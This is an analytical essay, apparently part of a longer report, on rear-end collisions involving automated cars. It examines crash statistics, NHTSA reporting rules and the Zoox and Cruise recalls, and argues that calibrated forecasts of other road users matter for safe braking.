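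A designer could instead solve the formula for the leader's braking and use the result as a limit. Suppose the gap is 25 m, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the follower keeps a constant speed for 1 s before braking at 4 m/s². The leader may then brake at no more than 4.4 m/s², which brings it to a stop in 45 m. Allowing for a response time of 1.6 s lowers the limit to 3.5 m/s² and lengthens the stop to 57 m. If the road ahead is clear for 57 m, the leader can protect nearly every follower without a learned model. If it is clear for only 40 m, the leader cannot stop in time within either limit and has to weigh a collision in front against one behind.

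In Hasuo's list, the fifth principle of RSS is that a driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so. A leader with a close follower can apply this principle only if it can estimate how the person behind will respond to each way of stopping.

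## Crashes, investigations and recalls of deployed vehicles

Researchers often cite crash statistics as a reason to model the driver behind an automated car. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that human drivers rear-ending automated vehicles account for 64.2% of crashes in mixed traffic, whereas rear-end collisions account for 28.3% of crashes when every driver is human.

### Where the 64.2% comes from

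Both percentages come from *Traffic Accidents with Autonomous Vehicles* by Petrović, Mijailović and Pešić (2020). Pokorny and Høye (2022) report in *Descriptive analysis of reports on autonomous vehicle collisions in California* that the sample was 53 collisions from 2015 to 2017. The 64.2% is therefore 34 crashes, and because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 77%. Pokorny and Høye describe the category only as rear-end collisions, without specifying which car was in front.

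Even a precise share of rear-end collisions would not show that people hit automated cars more often, because the share also rises when other crashes become less common. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, of which 28.3 are rear-end collisions. If an automated fleet has as many rear-end collisions over the same distance but 78% fewer crashes of every other kind, it has about 44 crashes, and 64.2% of them are rear-end collisions. Something like this may have happened in the sample, because broadside and pedestrian collisions made up 5.7% of the automated cars' crashes (three crashes), compared with 42% for conventional cars.

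### Crashes per mile

In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) compared how often automated and human-driven cars were hit from behind per mile driven. The automated-car data covered every company that tested in California between October 2014 and March 2020. The human baseline came from more than 3,500 people whose own cars carried cameras and motion sensors, so it includes minor bumps that nobody reported to the police. Other vehicles hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles and the human-driven cars 3.6 times.

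Much of that difference reflects where the cars drove. In business and industrial districts, the human rate was 7.6, which reduces the ratio from 4.8 to 2.3. The rates of the two largest fleets also differed. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a rate of 43.6 and drove mostly in central San Francisco, while Waymo, Google's sister company, had a rate of 10.4 and drove mostly in suburban Mountain View. Waymo's rate is slightly above the 95% interval for human drivers in business districts, which ends at 9.4, although Goodall places it within that interval. Waymo's own interval overlaps the human one.

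Goodall also examined whether hard braking was the cause. Automated cars that had already stopped had a rate of 8.9, against 1.8 for human-driven cars in business districts. For moving cars, the rates were 8.4 for automated and 6.5 for human-driven cars, a difference that was not statistically significant. Goodall concludes that where and when automated cars stop is a more plausible cause than how quickly they decelerate.

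The data are only weak evidence for that conclusion, because a car that brakes hard can stop before the driver behind hits it, and a crash report would then list it as stopped. In the earlier example of braking at 6 m/s², this happens when the following driver takes 1.25 to 1.67 s to react, and such drivers account for 93% of the collisions.

Unexpected stops are a reasonable explanation for some crashes. Many of the automated cars in Goodall's data were turning right when another car hit them. Pokorny and Høye cite earlier work that found that automated cars braked abruptly when a traffic light turned yellow, while the drivers behind expected them to continue. A driving policy that receives only gaps and speeds cannot represent this expectation.

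Newer data suggest the opposite. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded interstates and freeways, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
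|---|---|---|
| All crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Hit from behind, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Hit from behind, share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The second and third rows cover the same two-vehicle crashes. Per mile, a Waymo car is hit from behind 40% less often than a human-driven car, even though these crashes make up almost twice as large a share of its crashes.

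The 40% reduction is uncertain because it is based on only 13 crashes. The ratio of the two rates has a 95% interval of 0.35 to 1.03, so the data do not quite rule out equal rates. Nine more crashes would have removed the difference. The 91% reduction in running into the vehicle ahead is much more certain, with an interval for the ratio of 0.02 to 0.37.

Waymo has since reported about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than five times the distance in the study. In an earlier update, Waymo compared its crashes in which an airbag deployed with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. It had 8 crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 118. It had 17 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 26, and did not mark this difference as statistically significant. The smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes is unsurprising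 because a person often drives the car behind, although some of these crashes involve the Waymo car hitting the vehicle ahead.

These rates come from city streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the 2026 study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so the results are weak evidence about following at motorway speed. The rates also cover only Waymo, because no other company published the mileage that Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate comparable ones.

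### What the reporting rules do to the numbers

Goodall's rate for automated cars is 66 times the rate for Waymo in the 2026 study. The two rates differ in fleet, place, year and the definition of a crash. California requires companies to report any collision that causes property damage, however slight, while human drivers there typically report only damage above $1,000, and many do not report even that. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police.

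Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes under a Standing General Order if automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, the order covered any physical contact. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting thresholds to roughly those for police reports, so a fall in reported crashes after that date would not by itself mean that the cars had become safer.

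Raw counts from the federal database can mislead in other ways. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records, but many were duplicates or updates, leaving 977 separate incidents. They removed another 241, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or it was not really a crash, such as a parking gate arm coming down on the car. They judged that 22% of the remaining 736 were or might be serious enough to report to the police. Counting only those reduced the number of front-to-rear crashes from 262 to 53, so the choice of threshold alone can change a rate by a factor of about five.

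Front-to-rear crashes made up 36% of the 736 incidents and a similar share, 33%, of the more serious ones. Both shares are well below the 64.2% from 2015 to 2017, although the comparison is rough because the fleets and crash categories differ.

The categories can also hide rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues put any crash with a motorcyclist in a separate category, even if the motorcycle hit the automated car from behind. Two such crashes led to the investigation of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

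### Zoox brakes with a motorcycle behind

Zoox described both crashes to NHTSA. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, one of its test cars braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test car and crossed from the left side of the car's lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both cars had a safety driver.

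NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox vehicles in May 2024 and asked the company for data on hard braking. It closed the investigation with *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which concluded that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. One of the four did not meet the threshold for reporting under the Standing General Order.

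Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025, four months after it finished updating them. Shepardson and Sophia, reporting for Reuters, describe two software faults listed in the recall filing. The software could overreact to a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the light turned green, and could wrongly predict a collision when a motorcycle or bicycle approached quickly from behind. Zoox maintained that neither was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes not severe. It also told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred since 28 April 2024.

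In Las Vegas, the planner needed separate forecasts for the cyclist and the motorcyclist. If the cyclist had only a small chance of entering the car's path, gentler braking might have left enough room in front while giving the motorcyclist behind more time to react. Calibrated forecasts for both would have let the planner compare those risks, but they would not have determined how much risk to one person was acceptable to protect the other.

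In San Francisco, the forecast also needed to depend on the car's own plan. Suppose a motorcycle is 10 m behind the car and closing at 5 m/s. If neither vehicle changes speed, the rider has 2 s to steer around the car. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the rider has only 1.2 s. Rollouts for each plan would show that braking makes a rear-end collision more likely, which a single collision probability would not show even if it were well calibrated. Braking could make sense if the software predicted that the rider would pass and cut in, but Zoox's account does not specify what kind of collision the software predicted.

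The BRNN would be poorly suited to predicting this rider. Its state contains one gap and two speeds but no sideways position, and its training data came from ordinary highway lanes. High model uncertainty could at least warn the planner that the situation was unfamiliar, but the usual cautious response is to slow down, which was wrong here. A fallback for high uncertainty also has to account for what is behind the car.

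### Cruise misjudges a bus

In the Cruise case, the automated car was the follower. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco bus, which has two sections with a flexible joint between them. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives the sequence:

1. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of it.
2. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front section.
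3. The bus slowed within a few seconds.
4. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car began to brake too late.

According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car hit the bus at about 10 mph, damaging its own front fender and injuring nobody. Cruise updated the software within two days and later recalled the earlier versions, which had been on 300 vehicles.

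Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". The fault lay in how the software applied its assumption that the bus's two sections move together. The assumption was correct, but the software overrode the measured motion of the visible section with a guess about the hidden one.

Better estimates of uncertainty could have helped at that point. Suppose the sensors measure the rear section's speed as 4 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, while the software predicts that the hidden front section is moving at 8 m/s. The standard way to combine two estimates weights each by the inverse of its variance. If the software treats the prediction as equally precise, the combined speed is 6 m/s. If it uses a standard deviation of 2 m/s for the prediction because the front section is hidden, the combined speed is 4.1 m/s, which would justify braking.

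A Bayesian model of the bus driver would not have supplied this correction. The prediction for every sampled driver would have relied on the same faulty link between the two sections, so the samples could have clustered tightly around the wrong position. The BRNN has a similar weakness. Its $\omega$ noise allows for errors in the dynamics, but its equations do not increase that noise when part of a vehicle disappears from view. McAllister and colleagues' proposal to pass uncertainty from perception to prediction suits this crash better than a more flexible driver policy does.

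Cruise also concluded from its data and simulations that such a crash was exceptionally rare, and noted that its cars had driven more than a million miles with no one at the wheel. One crash in a million miles is compatible with a true rate between about 0.03 and 5.6 crashes per million miles, so the claim depends mainly on the simulations.

### Zoox misjudges a car in a driveway

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. This is the clearest documented case of overconfidence, although it did not involve car-following. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into its lane. The robotaxi could then plan its path accordingly and be unable to avoid a collision when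 the car stopped instead.

Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, simulations and analysis indicated that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and Zoox resumed service in areas with lower maximum speeds. It finished updating its vehicles on 17 April, and the recall covered 270 of them.

A driver who edges out may continue or stop, so the forecast should have two peaks. Suppose 60% of such drivers continue. If the software estimates 98%, a path that is safe only if the other car continues will seem to have a 2% risk instead of the true 40%. With the correct probabilities, the planner would probably have slowed down earlier or chosen a path that was safe in both cases.

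Acting early matters more at higher speeds. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop from 40 mph but only 10 m from 25 mph, so a slower car can wait longer to see what the other driver does. Calibration would not help if the forecast became accurate only when it was too late to stop.

Making every forecast wider might have prevented the driveway crash, but it would have worsened the fault in the earlier recall. If the software gave every cyclist near a crosswalk a substantial chance of riding into the car's path, the car would brake more often and risk being hit from behind each time. The forecasts need to be sharp as well as calibrated, so that the car slows only for the few people likely to move into its path. Developers would also have to check calibration separately for rare situations, such as the one in the driveway crash, and at different speeds.

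### Recalls since late 2025

Two later Zoox recalls had different causes. One, described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, covers software from before 19 December 2025 and concerns cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. Zoox attributed this to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Better predictions of other drivers would not fix the mislabelling or the route changes.

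The second recall followed an incident on 20 June 2026. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, an unoccupied car entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. The main problem was recognising the scene, but the incident also shows that automated cars still brake hard for things they detect late. A driver following in the smoke would have had little warning, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain few examples of how people respond in those conditions.

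### What the public records leave out

Cruise and Zoox both attributed crashes to wrong predictions, which is good evidence that prediction errors can contribute to crashes on real roads. Neither company published the prediction model involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether it already produced probability distributions, how it estimated them, or whether a BNN would have done better. The companies used words such as "confident", but this does not show that the software computed probabilities, since it could have acted on a single best guess.

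The companies also write the crash reports. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives in the federal database contained redactions, and that companies had redacted some completely. Pokorny and Høye, who judged fault from the companies' reports to California, warn that their results may favour the automated cars.

Crash records also omit cases in which the software made a similar forecast and no crash followed. If software gives a collision a 5% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may have been correct. To check calibration, an investigator would need records of every hard stop, including those without a collision. Each record would need to include the speed of the vehicle behind, its distance from the car, and the collision probability the software had calculated beforehand.

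NHTSA obtained part of such a record when Zoox supplied data on braking events that exceeded certain thresholds, including a deceleration threshold. The closing summary lists four collisions but not the number of hard stops.
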